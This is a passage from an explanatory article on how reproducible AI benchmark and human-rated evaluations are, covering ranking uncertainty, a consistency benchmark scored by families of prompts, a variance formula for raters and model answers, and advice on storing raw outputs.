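| GPT-OSS 120B | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

The ranking is more stable at the bottom of this table than at the top because the gaps there are larger. GPT-OSS 120B is 0.19 behind the next model, so it stays last in almost any selection of prompts. The top two models are only 0.02 apart. Scores also can't exceed 1, which tends to keep good models' scores close together. In a study where one model was far ahead and the weakest were nearly tied, the top of the ranking would be more stable.

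The 68% figure understates the uncertainty about first place, because MiniMax M2.1 completed only three prompts, with perfect overlap on two and about 0.89 on the third. The bootstrap only resamples those three results, so it can't show how the model would have done on the other prompts. Both MiniMax models had perfect scores on the only two prompts they both completed, so the gap between them in the table comes entirely from prompts they did not share.

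Sarkar's choices also affected the results. Some models had processed the same prompt in more than one round of testing, and a different rule for which round to use changed four of the eight rows. An earlier version of the study concluded that models from two companies were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that claim after finding that the testing program timed out after 60 seconds, which may be too short for models that reason at length before answering.

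### Right once or right every time

Average accuracy does not show how consistent a model is. Suppose model A always gets the same nine questions out of ten right and always fails the tenth, while model B has a 90% chance of getting each question right on any attempt. Both average 90%, but B's score varies between runs, and B gets a given question right four times in a row only 66% of the time.

Google DeepMind released a benchmark in November 2026 that measures this difference. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model passes a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each question.

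GPT-6.2 Astra came first among 18 models. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. The top five models passed an average of 85.8% of families, and the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%.

If Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all the prompts, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, where it gets nearly a third of answers wrong on average. Its overall score should vary less from run to run than it would if the same number of errors were spread evenly.

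The exam measures consistent correctness, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be repeatable but score zero. It also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong. The questions were less trivial for people than the exam's name implies, with human raters averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. Faisal gives no figure for how often people would get all 16 answers right.

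### When people rate the answers

In a human-rated study, variation in the model's answers adds to variation among the raters. A rerun captures the variation in answers only if the team generates new ones. The ReproNLP laboratories generally gave new raters the original outputs, so their finding that 75% of pairs of systems kept their order leaves out most of this variation. The HPV study did collect new answers, and the top-rated system changed between its first two rounds even though the same gynaecologists rated both.

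The variance formula from the simulations of panel sizes can show how much this matters. If raters score one answer per prompt from each system, and a rerun uses new raters and new answers to the same prompts, the part of the variance that can make the results differ is:

variance = g/N + r/K + e/(N × K)

As before, all K raters judge the answers to all N prompts. The new term, g, measures how much one system's lead on a prompt varies when both systems answer again. If the rerun uses stored answers, the g/N term is zero. The table uses the earlier invented values of r = 0.09 and e = 1 on a five-point scale. It sets g at 0.32, which assumes that half of the earlier variation between items came from chance differences in the answers.

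| Prompts | Raters | Typical difference between runs, stored answers | Typical difference between runs, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With 15 prompts and 100 raters, the comparison would look almost perfectly reproducible if rerun on stored answers, but new answers could easily reverse a lead of 0.1. With 500 prompts, random variation in the answers mostly averages out, and the small panel is the main problem. Collecting several answers per prompt also reduces g/N but requires more ratings.

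### Separating the model from the raters

A team that stores every answer can measure variation from the raters and variation from the model separately. To measure variation from the raters, it has a new panel score the stored answers. To measure variation from the model, it generates new answers with the same version and settings, mixes them with the old ones, and has one panel score them all without knowing which are which. Scoring both sets in the same session keeps a change in the raters' standards from being mistaken for a change in the model.

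A test can be repeated only if the model version is still available, so evaluators should use a dated version where a company offers one, or keep a copy of the weights if the model is open. They also need to report the exact prompt, temperature, provider, testing software, time and length limits, and date of each run. They should count failed requests separately from wrong answers.

Repeated runs reduce the randomness in the answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, which cuts the random variation between runs to a quarter. Its result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a margin of three points, probably mostly because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

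Sarkar recommends treating the raw output of every run as the main record of a study. The audit could check the models' lists for accuracy and recalculate the results under different rules only because 293 of the lists had survived. After a company withdraws a model, new raters can still judge its stored answers, but nobody can generate new answers to see how much they would have differed.
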